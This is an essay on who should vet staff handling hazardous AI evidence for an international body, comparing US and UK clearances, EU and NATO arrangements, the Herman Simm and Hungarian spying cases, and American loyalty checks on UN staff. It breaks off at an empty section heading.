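# Who should vet the people who handle hazardous AI evidence: their own governments or an international AI body

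## What vetting involves and who is able to do it

Personnel vetting is how a government or an employer decides whether to trust a person with secrets or dangerous material. Governments vet their own officials, soldiers and contractors. Vetting is harder for international organisations because their staff are citizens of many states, some of them rivals, and they have no police force or intelligence service to investigate anyone's past. The United Nations, NATO, the European Union and the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates have all had to decide who vets their staff. An international body that judged whether AI systems had crossed dangerous thresholds would have to decide this too. As of early December 2026, no such body exists, and no treaty has created an organisation whose staff read secret evidence about what AI systems can do.

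Suppose one did exist, and a Chinese cryptographer on its staff had to judge whether an unreleased American model could break widely used encryption. The case resembles a real one from December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and chose not to publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Until everyone has done so, though, a written account of the attack could be valuable to a thief or a spy.

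The Chinese assessor could not check the companies' conclusion without seeing some of what they withheld. A company that had fully broken a cipher could prove it without showing how, by decrypting a message that the assessor had made up. But that would not show how much of the work the model did and how much its expert users did, and an AI threshold would probably depend on that. To find out, the assessor needs the transcripts of the model's work, which contain the attack. The transcripts are hazardous AI evidence, meaning material that shows what an AI system can do and that, if it leaked, would help an attacker or expose a state's or company's secrets.

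So far the US government has looked for a national solution. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said the National Security Agency was considering whether to require US clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. The agency also wanted to see any significant finding first. One of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements. In June the government had restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality alone. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use them. Anthropic could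 not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

Under rules like these, a foreign assessor could not read the transcripts. For the United States to grant access, the assessor's own government or the international body would have to vouch for the assessor.

### The steps of a clearance

A clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Officials make this decision after investigating the person's identity, record, finances, contacts and loyalties, using government files and legal powers. The United States and Britain publish their procedures in some detail, and the two are similar enough to describe together. In both countries, people cannot apply on their own behalf and need an employer or agency to sponsor them.

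Vetting starts with identity. *National security vetting*, the British government's guide to clearance levels, says that the employer confirms who the person is, their right to work, their job history and any "unspent" convictions, meaning those that the law still requires them to disclose. An international organisation could do nearly all of this. It can inspect a passport, write to a university about a diploma, ring former employers and ask the applicant to bring a police certificate. But the passport and the certificate usually come from the applicant's home state, meaning their country of nationality. If that state wanted to place an intelligence officer under a false name, it could issue genuine papers. A scientist with twenty years of papers and co-authors in several countries is much harder to invent than a junior administrator.

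The next step is a questionnaire. Any organisation can issue one, but the penalties for a false answer differ. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most American background investigations, warns applicants in *Investigations & Clearance Process* that lying or leaving things out can lead to dismissal, a bar on federal employment and prosecution. An international organisation can ask the same questions and require a declaration of interests covering past employers, grants, shareholdings and relatives in government. It can dismiss a person who lied but cannot prosecute them.

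Governments have the greatest advantage over an international body in checking records. In Britain, even a fairly low clearance, the Counter Terrorist Check, includes a search of spent and unspent convictions and of the files of the Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency. The next level up adds a check of credit history. Developed Vetting, for people who regularly handle top secret material, adds a full review of the person's finances. American investigators run fingerprints against police databases and search the records of courts, employers, schools and creditors.

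American agencies can also look beyond what the applicant tells them. Under the U.S. Code's *Requests by authorized investigative agencies*, an agency may ask banks and credit bureaus for a government employee's records, and travel companies for records of the employee's trips abroad. The companies have 30 days to produce them. The head of the agency can forbid them to tell anyone about the request by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or damage an investigation. The employee must have consented in advance, as a condition of access to secrets. The agency also needs one of three grounds: there are credible signs that the employee is passing secrets to a foreign power, the employee has debts or wealth that the agency cannot explain, or the employee had the opportunity to disclose secrets that a foreign power is known to have obtained. A separate confidentiality law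 still protects tax returns.

An organisation without such powers can still ask applicants for their financial records. British vetting officers ask for three months of bank and card statements, loan and mortgage papers and payslips, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the government's guide for applicants. But the applicant chooses which accounts to mention, and only a state can get records of the others from the bank. Even a state's powers may not reach records held abroad. The American power over travel records covers companies within the United States, and the British government notes that a person's residence may affect which checks it makes. If the Chinese cryptographer has lived mostly in China, the police, bank and intelligence files are there, and neither the international body nor Washington could compel anyone to hand them over.

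Interviews in principle need no special powers. A British vetting interview usually lasts about three hours and covers loyalty, family, drugs, money, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies. The officer is looking for anything that would leave the person open to bribery or blackmail. American investigators may also question friends, colleagues, landlords and neighbours. An international organisation could interview the applicant and call referees, but it would need the local government's consent to send investigators to question people in Shanghai or San Francisco. The larger handicap is that its interviewer would have little to check the answers against. In *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide that the research institute RAND produced for the US government, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues describe the interview as a way to test the questionnaire and explore discrepancies and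 omissions, but most discrepancies come to light only when the interviewer already has the records.

In the United States, an adjudicator in the sponsoring agency then decides whether to grant the clearance. Adjudicators apply government-wide guidelines, but agencies can still differ over which risks they will accept. British assessors weigh how serious any worrying conduct was, how often it happened, whether it exposes the person to pressure and how open the person has been about it. Someone who loses a clearance can usually appeal within the organisation and then to an independent panel, but may never learn the full reasons. An international organisation could supply the judgement and fair procedure this work requires if it had the person's file, but a government is unlikely to hand over a file that contains intelligence on its own citizen. It is more realistic for the state to keep the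 file and pass on a verdict, which is roughly how the European Union divides the work with its member states.

Access requires more than a clearance. Walsh and colleagues list three conditions for access in the American system: the person is eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a validated need to know the particular information. The third corresponds to what an international organisation would call authorisation, its own decision to let a cleared person see particular material. That decision requires no police powers. For example, whoever keeps the transcripts can decide that an assessor may read ten pages of them in a guarded room without taking notes.

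The final step, renewal, again involves the state. Britain formally reviews a Developed Vetting clearance after seven years at most. It reviews a Security Check, the level for regular access to secret material, after ten years, or seven for some contractors. The United States has been replacing periodic reinvestigation with continuous automated checks, which cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime and credit, among other categories, and a new questionnaire every five years. An international body could ask its staff for a new declaration every year, but it could not receive an alert when one of them ran up debts or was arrested in their home country.

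The British government tells applicants that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability. How well personal traits predict an insider attack is also uncertain enough that the US Defense Department paid PERSEREC, its personnel security research centre, to assess the evidence. So an international organisation that vetted people itself would give up some useful assurance, but not certainty.

Vetting people without a government clearance has a precedent. Just Security explains that American arms-export rules allow certain transfers of military technology to a company's foreign employees if the company either relies on a clearance from the host government or screens the employees itself. The company's own screening looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. Other laws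 can make independent vetting difficult, however. Few counterintelligence analysts would want a candidate to read their report, but in California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer who commissions an outside investigation must get the candidate's written permission and offer them a copy.

The test would also work badly at an international AI body. Just Security cites one count in which 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, so contact with Chinese nationals is a normal part of AI research. A Chinese assessor would be on the staff partly because of their ties to China, so a test that treats such ties as the warning sign would reject the people whose presence made the body acceptable to Beijing.

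### Freelance leaks and home-state direction

What vetting can achieve depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. One danger is the freelance leak, in which an assessor discloses the material for personal reasons or on behalf of a third party, against the wishes of the home state. National clearance systems developed in response to this danger. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990. Sixty percent had volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy, and foreign intelligence services, family or friends had recruited the rest. Money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalty for 22 percent. Because of cases like these, investigators look for debts, grievances and foreign attachments, and the home state holds most of the relevant records.

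China's government also has reasons to vet its assessors carefully. Many of the protocols that secure American bank transfers also secure Chinese ones, so Beijing would not want a criminal gang to learn how to attack them. China could also lose its place in the assessment if investigators traced a leak to a Chinese assessor. This common interest is weaker for other kinds of evidence. If the transcripts exposed only an American company's training methods, a leak would not directly harm China, and its government might investigate the assessor's past less thoroughly.

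The other danger is home-state direction, in which people pass on information or shade their findings because their own government tells them to. A home-state clearance gives a rival state almost no assurance against this. DCSA requires people who work for the US government to be of "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States". That standard would hardly reassure a Chinese official about an American assessor, since loyal Americans are the most likely to do as Washington asks. Likewise, the more thoroughly Beijing has vetted its cryptographer, the less Washington can learn from the result about whose instructions the cryptographer would follow.

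The investigation may even make it easier for the home state to direct the people it vets. After a three-hour interview about money, family and past drug use, the state knows how a person could be pressured, and it can withdraw their clearance if they don't do what it wants.

Independent vetting does only slightly better against direction by an assessor's home government. An organisation might discover that a candidate had hidden years of work for a military laboratory, but it can't overhear a government's instructions. Even an assessor who was fully independent when appointed still has parents, property and perhaps a future career at home, which the government could use to apply pressure. Guarding against one form of direction can also increase the risk of the other. Having assessors of several nationalities check one another's work makes it harder for any of them to shade a finding, but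 it also means more people learn the details of an attack and could take them home.

### Who vets and who employs

Vetting does little to stop governments from instructing staff, so international organisations have mostly tried to address the problem through the terms of employment. A seconded expert is on loan from a government and expects to return to it. Career international staff work for the organisation, are paid by it and may not take instructions from any government.

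The classic statement of that duty is in the United Nations Charter's chapter on the Secretariat, *Chapter XV*. Under Article 100, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government" or from any other outside authority. Each member state also undertakes to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. Article 101 leaves appointments to the Secretary-General, who must look above all for efficiency, competence and integrity, and must pay due regard to recruiting as widely across the world as possible. Neither article contains a procedure for finding out whether a staff member or a government has broken these commitments.

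One body can employ an assessor while another vets them, as the examples in the table show. The two roles are easy to confuse because experts on loan from a government often arrive with that government's clearance.

| | Home state employs (seconded experts) | Organisation employs (career international staff) |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state vets** | NATO's International Military Staff: member countries lend the officers and clear them | European Commission: the EU pays the officials, and their home countries investigate those who need classified material |
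| **Organisation vets** | No clear example | International Atomic Energy Agency: the agency hires its nuclear inspectors, who hold no national clearance for the work |

The cell is empty because a government that lends an officer for sensitive work has normally checked that officer already, and an organisation that distrusted those checks would have little reason to borrow the officer.

Changing who employs someone also has different effects from changing who vets them. If the Chinese cryptographer moves from a government post to a permanent one at the international body, Beijing loses control over their salary and promotion. That makes it harder for Beijing to direct the cryptographer, but nobody learns anything new about the cryptographer's debts. If the body then takes over the vetting as well, Beijing loses its say over who gets the job, and the body loses access to the police and bank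 records that might have warned it of a leak that Beijing hadn't directed.

The European Commission's position in the table is a compromise between these. The home state no longer pays the official but still conducts the vetting investigation, so it can withdraw its approval and end the official's access to secrets. This would be a problem under the UN Charter, because a state that can block the clearance of its own nationals can influence appointments that Article 101 gives to the Secretary-General alone.

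## The European Union and NATO: the home state investigates and the organisation authorises

The European Commission, the EU's executive, leaves background investigations to the member states, then decides itself who may read classified documents. NATO divides the work in nearly the same way. Two spying cases have tested this arrangement. An Estonian official betrayed his own government by passing NATO secrets to Russia, and Hungarian intelligence officers tried to recruit Hungarians who worked for the EU.

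### How the Commission clears an official

Suppose the Commission appoints a Hungarian engineer to a permanent post that involves classified papers. Under the chapter *Personnel Security* of Commission Decision 2015/444, the engineer needs an authorisation to read anything marked "confidential" or higher, which covers the top three of the EU's four classification levels. For the lowest level, "restricted", a briefing and a need to know the contents are enough. The decision also applies to the staff of the Commission's AI Office.

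The Commission's security office starts by sending the engineer a questionnaire from Hungary's national security authority. The rule is that the questionnaire comes from the state under whose nationality the Commission appointed the official, so someone with two EU passports goes through only one state's procedure. The engineer must agree in writing to the investigation, and anyone who refuses cannot hold a post that requires access.

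The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sends its own staff through the same process. According to the EDPS's *Security Clearance Procedures*, every member state has its own questionnaire. The forms cover money, health, travel, drug and alcohol use, and any conduct that could expose the person to pressure. Some also ask about the finances and travel of parents, in-laws and former spouses. The Commission checks only that the form is complete before sending it on, and keeps no copy. The forms go to the police intelligence service in Denmark, the defence general staff in Greece, and the foreign ministries in Finland and Sweden.

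Hungarian investigators then look into the engineer's past under Hungarian law. The Commission must tell them anything relevant it already knows, but the Hungarian authority sends back only its overall assessment. Under Article 11 of *Personnel Security*, the Commission may authorise access for up to five years if Hungary gives an assurance that it knows of nothing adverse that would call the engineer's "loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability" into question. The engineer must also attend a security briefing, acknowledge the rules in force and have a need to know the particular information.

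If Hungary gives no such assurance, the engineer can ask the Commission's security office for a hearing. The office may ask Hungary for an explanation, which Hungary provides as far as its law allows. If Hungary then confirms its assessment, the Commission cannot issue the authorisation. The engineer can appeal in Hungary against the investigation, and under the EU's Staff Regulations against the Commission's decision. The second appeal is unlikely to achieve much by itself, because the Commission had no choice.

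The Commission can therefore be stricter than Hungary but never more lenient. The wording allows it to withhold an authorisation after a favourable assessment, set an early expiry date, or decide that the engineer doesn't need to see a file. It can't admit someone whom Hungary has rejected, and it has no investigators of its own to show that Hungary was wrong. If Hungary later withdraws its assurance and confirms adverse information, the Commission must end the engineer's access and keep them out of any post where they might endanger security. The Commission explains the reasons only "where appropriate", and national law governs what it may reveal. A government that resented an official's work on, say, the misuse of EU funds could end the official's access to secrets, and the main obstacle would be its own courts.

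A slow government can keep an official from sensitive work, just as a hostile one can. Authorisations normally come up for renewal every five years. If the home state reports nothing adverse within two months of the renewal request, the Commission may extend the old authorisation by up to 12 months. If the state has still not replied when the extension ends, the Commission must move the official to duties that need no authorisation. The 12-month limit suggests roughly how long the Commission expects to wait for the slower national authorities.

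### Experts on loan from governments

The Commission can appoint a career official before arranging the security investigation, but seconded national experts must have their clearance before they start. The annex to Commission Decision 2019/1961, *Categories of staff who may have access to CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL*, makes prior clearance a condition of the experts' access to confidential and secret papers, and bars trainees from both without exception. Eurojust, the EU agency through which national prosecutors cooperate, also collects proof of clearance from seconded experts and from the prosecutors governments send to it, according to its *Collecting proof of security clearance for access to EU classified information* (2025).

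A small difference in wording suggests that the Commission has less discretion over these experts than over officials. It "may" authorise an official after a satisfactory investigation, but it "will" authorise an expert who presents a valid national clearance, at the equivalent level and for no longer than the secondment lasts. It can still withhold a file from an expert who has no need to see it.

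The home state's refusal to grant clearance also affects career officials and seconded experts differently. A career official whose clearance fails may have to change posts but still works for the EU. An expert without a clearance never starts the sensitive job, and one who has it still depends on the home government for a career after Brussels. The expert is therefore more exposed to direction by the home state, even when the same national authority has investigated both. The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report* puts seconded experts at about 10 percent of staff in sensitive areas of the departments for home affairs, financial services and taxation. The EU's auditors were worried about continuity when these experts go home, which is a separate problem from their loyalty while they are there.

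### The proposed common rules

EU institutions have had separate security rules, although the Commission accepts authorisations that other EU institutions have granted. In 2022 the Commission proposed a single regulation for all of them. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* (2022), the home state would still investigate and each institution would still authorise its own staff. But every institution would have to recognise the others' authorisations, so an official who moved from the Commission to an EU agency would keep their authorisation, and the new employer would only have to notify the national authority. Institutions could also accept clearances from non-EU countries that have an agreement with the EU on protecting secrets. In exceptional cases, after checking with the national authority, they could let someone start work before the full investigation was over.

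The Council of the EU (2025), where member states' governments negotiate, circulated comments on a revised draft in which Belgium objected to several of these shortcuts. When an official changes employer, Belgium wanted the national authority to issue a new clearance or explicitly approve the transfer, rather than have its silence count as consent. Belgium also opposed automatic extensions for late renewals and wanted any break in service longer than six months to end the clearance. Under the Commission's present rules, the Commission must ask the home state whether the clearance is still valid only if the break exceeds 12 months. Belgium also doubted that a security briefing every three years would be enough, since it asks for one every year at secret level.

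These points reflect a disagreement about whose decision a clearance is. Belgium holds that the EU authorisation becomes invalid as soon as the national clearance ends, whereas the Commission's current procedure lets it ask the national authority for an explanation first. Belgium also asked how a hearing at an EU institution would fit with its own appeals, which have a strict 30-day deadline. Belgian applicants can appeal if the authority refuses them or takes longer than the law allows, but the Commission's rules offer no comparable remedy when a home state is slow.

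The governments have been slow to settle the matter. The Council of the EU (2025) put the personnel chapter on a committee agenda late that year for examination, without asking for endorsement. The Austrian Parliament's file, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), records another redraft on 3 December. In June 2026, more than four years after the Commission proposed the regulation, the Austrian Parliament (2026) listed it among the papers for a meeting of the Council's Security Committee. If EU members need this long to agree on when one institution may rely on another's paperwork, rival states would probably need longer to agree to rely on each other's investigations.

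### NATO's minimum standard

NATO also relies on its members to investigate, but the allies have agreed on what an investigation must include. Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), each ally investigates its own nationals and decides whether to grant, refuse or revoke their clearances. The heads of NATO bodies decide which posts need a clearance and authorise access to classified information.

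For material up to secret level, the inquiries must cover at least the past five years and include a questionnaire, an identity check and a search of police and security records. For top secret material, they must go back ten years, or seven if the investigators also hold interviews, and cover finances, education, employment and military service. The directive also lists grounds for concern, including contact with hostile intelligence services, serious debts, unexplained wealth, drug use, and relatives through whom someone could apply pressure. Each ally decides how much weight to give each item. Debts or a vulnerable spouse, for example, need not rule out a person whose loyalty is otherwise beyond dispute.

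The allies also help fill gaps in one another's records. If the person has lived or worked in other countries, the investigating ally can ask those countries to make checks. When a staff member's clearance comes up for renewal, the country that hosts the NATO body searches its own files at the home state's request. Belgium can therefore check an American who has spent ten years at NATO headquarters in Brussels. For a Chinese assessor who had studied in California, the equivalent would be the American police searching their files on behalf of Beijing.

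The agreed minimum allows considerable variation. A clearance can last up to ten years for secret material and seven for top secret, while the Commission's authorisations expire after five. Some allies issue temporary clearances or extend old ones, and others can't under their laws. Countries also need different amounts of notice for a renewal, and NATO keeps a table of how early to apply to each. NATO is more lenient than the Commission about late renewals. A NATO body may let the person carry on for as long as the home state confirms that the renewal is under way, provided the body accepts the risk and reviews its decision every six months.

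In exceptional cases, NATO can also use its own judgement in place of the home state's. In wartime or a period of rising tension, the head of a NATO body may let an uncleared person see secrets if this is absolutely necessary and there is no reasonable doubt about their loyalty. The head can also let an interpreter without the right clearance see specific papers if the work needs a native speaker. A general or a civilian of equal rank can give a cleared person one-time access to material one level above their clearance.

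### Herman Simm

Because allies share documents, one country's mistake exposes all of them. Estonia made such a mistake with Herman Simm, a former national police chief who joined its defence ministry in August 1995. The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* says Simm collected papers for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, from that summer until his arrest in September 2008. From June 2004 to November 2006, while spying for Russia, he ran Estonia's National Security Authority, the office that exchanged secret papers with NATO and the EU and issued the certificates officials needed to read them.

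Investigators found that Simm had collected at least 362 classified documents from foreign states and international organisations, 33 of them at secret level. He had also gathered at least 2,908 internal papers on defence policy, communications systems and other subjects. He admitted his guilt after his arrest, and in February 2009 an Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. Two Russian diplomats lost their accreditation at NATO headquarters, and another court later released Simm on parole (Associated Press, 2019).

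Simm had passed his background checks. As a young officer in the Soviet police he had been in contact with the KGB, the Soviet security service, and he was one of its informants from 1985 to 1991. KGB files might have revealed this, but Estonia, unlike Latvia and Lithuania, had no lists of the KGB's officers and agents after the service closed there. Estonia therefore lacked the relevant records, which are a home state's great advantage in vetting. Estonian law also gave the Security Police only ten days for a check, and a refusal needed reasons that would stand up in court.

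The agency wrote in its defence that it had vetted Simm before the SVR recruited him. That is hard to reconcile with its own chronology, in which he was already collecting papers in the summer of 1995 and first held a top secret permit that November. Later checks, made while he was working for the SVR, also found nothing. Estonia's formal standards were not to blame either, since NATO experts had examined its system before the country joined the alliance and found that it met the requirements.

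Simm leaked on his own initiative, and Estonia failed to prevent it despite having every reason to. But once counterintelligence officers suspected him, the state watched him for about four months, searched his home and summer house, and proved that he had received 1.3 million kroons, or about €83,000. No international organisation could have done this. Partner services in other countries helped, as did people who reported approaches by Simm's Russian handler, who was posing as a Portuguese citizen. The court convicted Simm less than six months after his arrest. The case therefore supports the home state's powers of surveillance and prosecution more than its clearances. NATO's members evidently saw no better alternative, since their 2020 directive still leaves investigations to each ally.

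### Hungary's approaches to EU staff

In October 2025 the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36 and its Belgian and German partners reported that Hungary had tried to recruit its own citizens inside the EU institutions. According to VSquare (2025), a friendly Hungarian diplomat met one Commission employee two to four times a year, usually in parks, and wanted to hear about EU affairs and office gossip. bne IntelliNews' *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels* (2026) adds that Hungarian operatives reportedly studied the backgrounds of Hungarians at EU bodies and tried to recruit some of them.

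The report of the Commission's internal investigation, dated April 2026 and seen by Politico, confirmed that Hungary had posted intelligence officers to its mission to the EU between 2013 and 2016. The officers had approached EU officials, mostly Hungarians, for internal information on policies that mattered to Budapest. The Commission found no serious security breach, and Zsiros (2026) reported in *EU clears Hungary's Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe* that it also found no evidence that the officers had recruited any of its staff. The investigation cleared Olivér Várhelyi, the Hungarian commissioner, who had led the mission from 2015 to 2019 and denied knowing about the network. Budapest denied the allegations, according to TVP World's *Hungary spy scandal resurfaces EU recruitment claims meet Ukraine convoy probe*.

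The lack of evidence against any employee is only mildly reassuring. Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026) reports that the Commission said it could not attribute responsibility to anyone beyond the intelligence officers "with the limited tools currently available". Estonia had caught Simm by watching him and searching his home, whereas the Commission was asking about meetings in parks roughly ten years earlier. The government that knew most about those meetings was itself under suspicion.

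A Hungarian clearance could not have protected the Commission from these approaches, because the state that vouched for the engineer's loyalty would also have employed the diplomat who invited the engineer to the park. No published finding connects the approaches to clearance files, although the engineer's questionnaire would have been useful to anyone planning an approach. If the Commission came to suspect that the engineer was working for Hungary, Article 11 would require it to notify the Hungarian national security authority.

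Politicians are largely exempt from these procedures. Members of the Commission have access to secrets because of their office, and the rules require only that they receive a security briefing. Even so, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that Várhelyi had obtained a clearance in 2019, before the allegations existed. Under NATO's rules, national law governs ministers' access. In March 2026, DW covered a Washington Post report that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had regularly phoned his Russian counterpart during breaks in EU meetings to describe the discussions. The Commission demanded an explanation without treating the report as confirmed. If the report was accurate, better vetting of officials would not have prevented the disclosures.

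### Why allies accept one another's clearances

The system works mainly because the members fear the same outsiders. Under NATO's directive, investigators must look for links to foreign states that may threaten the alliance or any of its members. When Estonia checks an applicant for ties to Russia, it does what France or Canada would want. Estonia's mistakes also harm Estonia itself. Simm's papers included at least 24 documents containing Estonian state secrets.

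Agreements between the governments add to this common interest. NATO's minimum standards bind every ally, and the EU's members have a separate agreement on protecting the classified information they exchange in the EU's interest. Because of these commitments, France knows what Estonia's investigation of an applicant should have covered, even though they do not entitle France to read the file. They also give an ally grounds for complaint if another government falls short of them.

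Hungary's approaches fell outside this common interest. Hungary and the EU were in dispute over the rule of law and media freedom, and the intelligence officers wanted to know what the Commission was planning for Hungary. A Hungarian clearance gave no assurance against that, because Hungary did not want to prevent it.

NATO's rules for outsiders depend explicitly on trust between governments. An ally may let a citizen of a non-NATO country who serves in the ally's armed forces or administration see the alliance's secrets if an operation or other specified activity requires it. The ally must have cleared the person as rigorously as a NATO citizen, be able to punish a leak, and be willing to share its own secrets of the same kind and level with the person's country. For the Chinese cryptographer, the last condition would require Washington to be willing to share similar American secrets with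 Beijing. If it were, it would have little reason to worry about whose instructions the cryptographer followed, and vetting would only have to guard against leaks made on the cryptographer's own initiative.

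## American loyalty investigations of United Nations staff from 1949

The United Nations could not copy NATO's system, because its members included both the United States and the Soviet Union and shared no outside enemy. At first the American government thought member states should stay out of vetting altogether. Matthews (1953) recalled in *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, a secret circular to 62 American posts abroad, that the government had pressed for rules that let the UN appoint staff freely. For the same reason, the government neither recommended nor cleared Americans for UN jobs.

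Soon after taking office, Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, asked the US government to find him well-qualified Americans. It refused because it did not want to appear to influence his choices, Lie said in a speech to the UN General Assembly that a delegate quoted at its *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953). Lie had to recruit a large staff quickly, often without adequate information. Many of the Americans whom senators later questioned had come to him from US government service, and nobody had warned him about them.

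### From secret comments to public hearings

In 1949 the State Department began commenting secretly on Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to it. Accounts differ over whose idea this was. According to the National Archives' *Classification 138*, a guide to the FBI's files on the later programme, Lie asked for the checks despite objections from the Soviet Union, Canada and UN staff groups. Matthews attributed the arrangement to the department's own worry about communists in the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. Department officials were still trying to establish how the arrangement had begun later in 1953.

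The comments were of limited use to Lie because American secrecy rules kept them very short and he believed he had no authority to dismiss people for being communists. When he removed one, he had to rely on some other power under the Staff Regulations.

In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee began questioning American staff about communism and espionage. Several refused to answer under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from incriminating themselves. According to *Plate Glass and Politics*, an account from the time in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, the subcommittee called about 30 Secretariat members. It questioned in secret those who answered everything, and held public hearings only for those who refused to answer or admitted to having been communists. Under this pressure Lie suspended or dismissed about 13 people in the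 first two weeks, and eventually dismissed more than 20. The grand jury criticised the UN and the State Department but indicted nobody.

Lie announced his resignation that November. Senator Pat McCarran attributed this to the hearings, although the Soviet bloc had refused to recognise Lie as Secretary-General since 1950 because of his stand on the Korean War. A few days after the announcement, Abraham Feller, the UN's chief legal adviser, killed himself.

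Lie had meanwhile asked three lawyers, an American, a Briton and a Belgian, what he could do about the staff who would not answer. They advised him not to employ any American if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the person had engaged, or was likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States. Time magazine reported that the lawyers thought this covered active members of the US Communist Party. They also thought that the US government should give Lie the information he needed to decide, and that all member states should respect his sole responsibility for choosing staff. Lie then announced that he would dismiss anyone who refused to answer the subcommittee's questions.

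### The procedure under Executive Order 10422

On 9 January 1953, less than two weeks before he left office, President Harry Truman issued an order that set up a formal system based on the lawyers' advice about information. The order applied to every American working for the UN or seeking a job there. Other international organisations could join by agreement with the State Department.

The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) sets out the procedure as later presidents amended it. The Secretary-General sent the name of the person to be investigated to the State Department. For junior posts of up to six months, the department searched only its own files. For all other posts, the government's personnel office searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and any other relevant agency. If a search turned up something "derogatory", the FBI carried out a full field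 investigation, sending agents to ask about the person.

The FBI's report went to the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, made up of at least three officials from the personnel office. If the report was unfavourable, the person received a written summary of the allegations and could have a hearing, with a lawyer and witnesses. The board could withhold anything it thought would endanger national security. It then sent an advisory opinion to the State Department, which passed it to the Secretary-General.

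The board had to decide whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government. It could consider espionage, leaks and whether the person had advocated sedition or revolution. The original version of the order, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422*, also counted "sympathetic association" with any group the attorney general had designated as subversive. That version required a full FBI investigation of everyone on the internationally recruited staff, whether or not the first check had found anything. In 1958 the government's budget office recommended using the FBI only when the first check found derogatory information.

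Unlike ordinary clearances, these investigations were not meant to protect secrets, because the UN had no American ones. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, had assured a senator of this a few months earlier in *The Secretary of State to Senator Alexander Wiley* (1952). He also accepted that communist governments would send communists to the Secretariat. A Polish communist could therefore hold a job there that was closed to an American communist. The order measured a person's loyalty to their home state, which is weak evidence of whether the UN could trust them.

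### How advisory the opinions were

On paper, the Secretary-General had more freedom than the European Commission has today, because he could still employ someone after reading an unfavourable opinion. The board asked whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty, whereas he was supposed to ask whether there were reasonable grounds for believing that the person was, or was likely to be, engaged in subversion.

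Matthews thought this difference would help persuade other governments that Washington was not trying to destroy the Secretary-General's independence. He also hoped the information would lead the Secretary-General to the same conclusion as the board. A State Department official was blunter in private, telling the board in August 1953 that evidence of "extreme political activity" would help the Secretary-General get rid of "undesirable Americans" (Franklin 1953, *Memorandum for the Files*). Four employees had refused to fill in the forms, and the department was arranging to have them investigated anyway.

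The Secretary-General also had to consider what Congress might do if he ignored the opinions. Matthews expected it to withhold money from the UN or forbid Americans to work there without a clearance. The Senate did pass a bill requiring clearance, reprinted in the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *State Department Security* (1966), but it never became law. Under the bill, an American who took a UN job without the attorney general's clearance would have faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The State Department did not support it, and could present Truman's order to other governments as the milder option. But Matthews thought most of those governments would accept the lawyers' advice only if they believed American support for the UN depended on it.

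The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Health Organization (WHO) would not let the FBI interview their employees or see their files, but the FBI could still question an applicant's neighbours and former employers. The WHO had also agreed in 1953 to wait for the government's report before it hired an American. Lie had been more accommodating at the UN. In "Le secrétariat des Nations Unies", an article in the French newspaper *Combat*, Laugier complained that Lie had let the American government extend its inquiries to UN staff inside the organisation's own buildings.

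That agreement let the United States delay the hiring of Americans, even though its opinions on them were only advisory. The UN itself kept Americans off its payroll until their investigations were complete. The Secretary-General could overrule an unfavourable opinion, but he could do little if the United States sent no opinion at all.

### What the investigations found

The National Archives gives no figure for how many people the government investigated, but says in its guide that "very few" had links to communist groups. In 1975 the FBI said that the main subversive problem at the UN was Russian nationals, not Americans.

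In *Hinton v. Devine*, one of two court cases that later went against the order, Troutman (1986) cited testimony to Congress that only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds as of 1963. According to the same testimony, the organisations had "in many instances" decided not to select an applicant for that reason. The programme therefore affected applicants much more than existing staff.

The State Department had expected applicants to be easier to exclude than employees. According to Franklin, an official explained that a Secretary-General who dismissed an employee might have to answer to a tribunal, but could simply choose another applicant if an investigation looked unpromising. The board therefore decided to share unfinished findings more freely about applicants than about employees, so an applicant could be refused a job because of an allegation that a hearing would have disproved.

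The checks uncovered little, but they may still have been useful if they deterred some people with something to hide from applying. They could also have discouraged people whose only problem was an unpopular opinion or an old friendship.

### The case for the investigations

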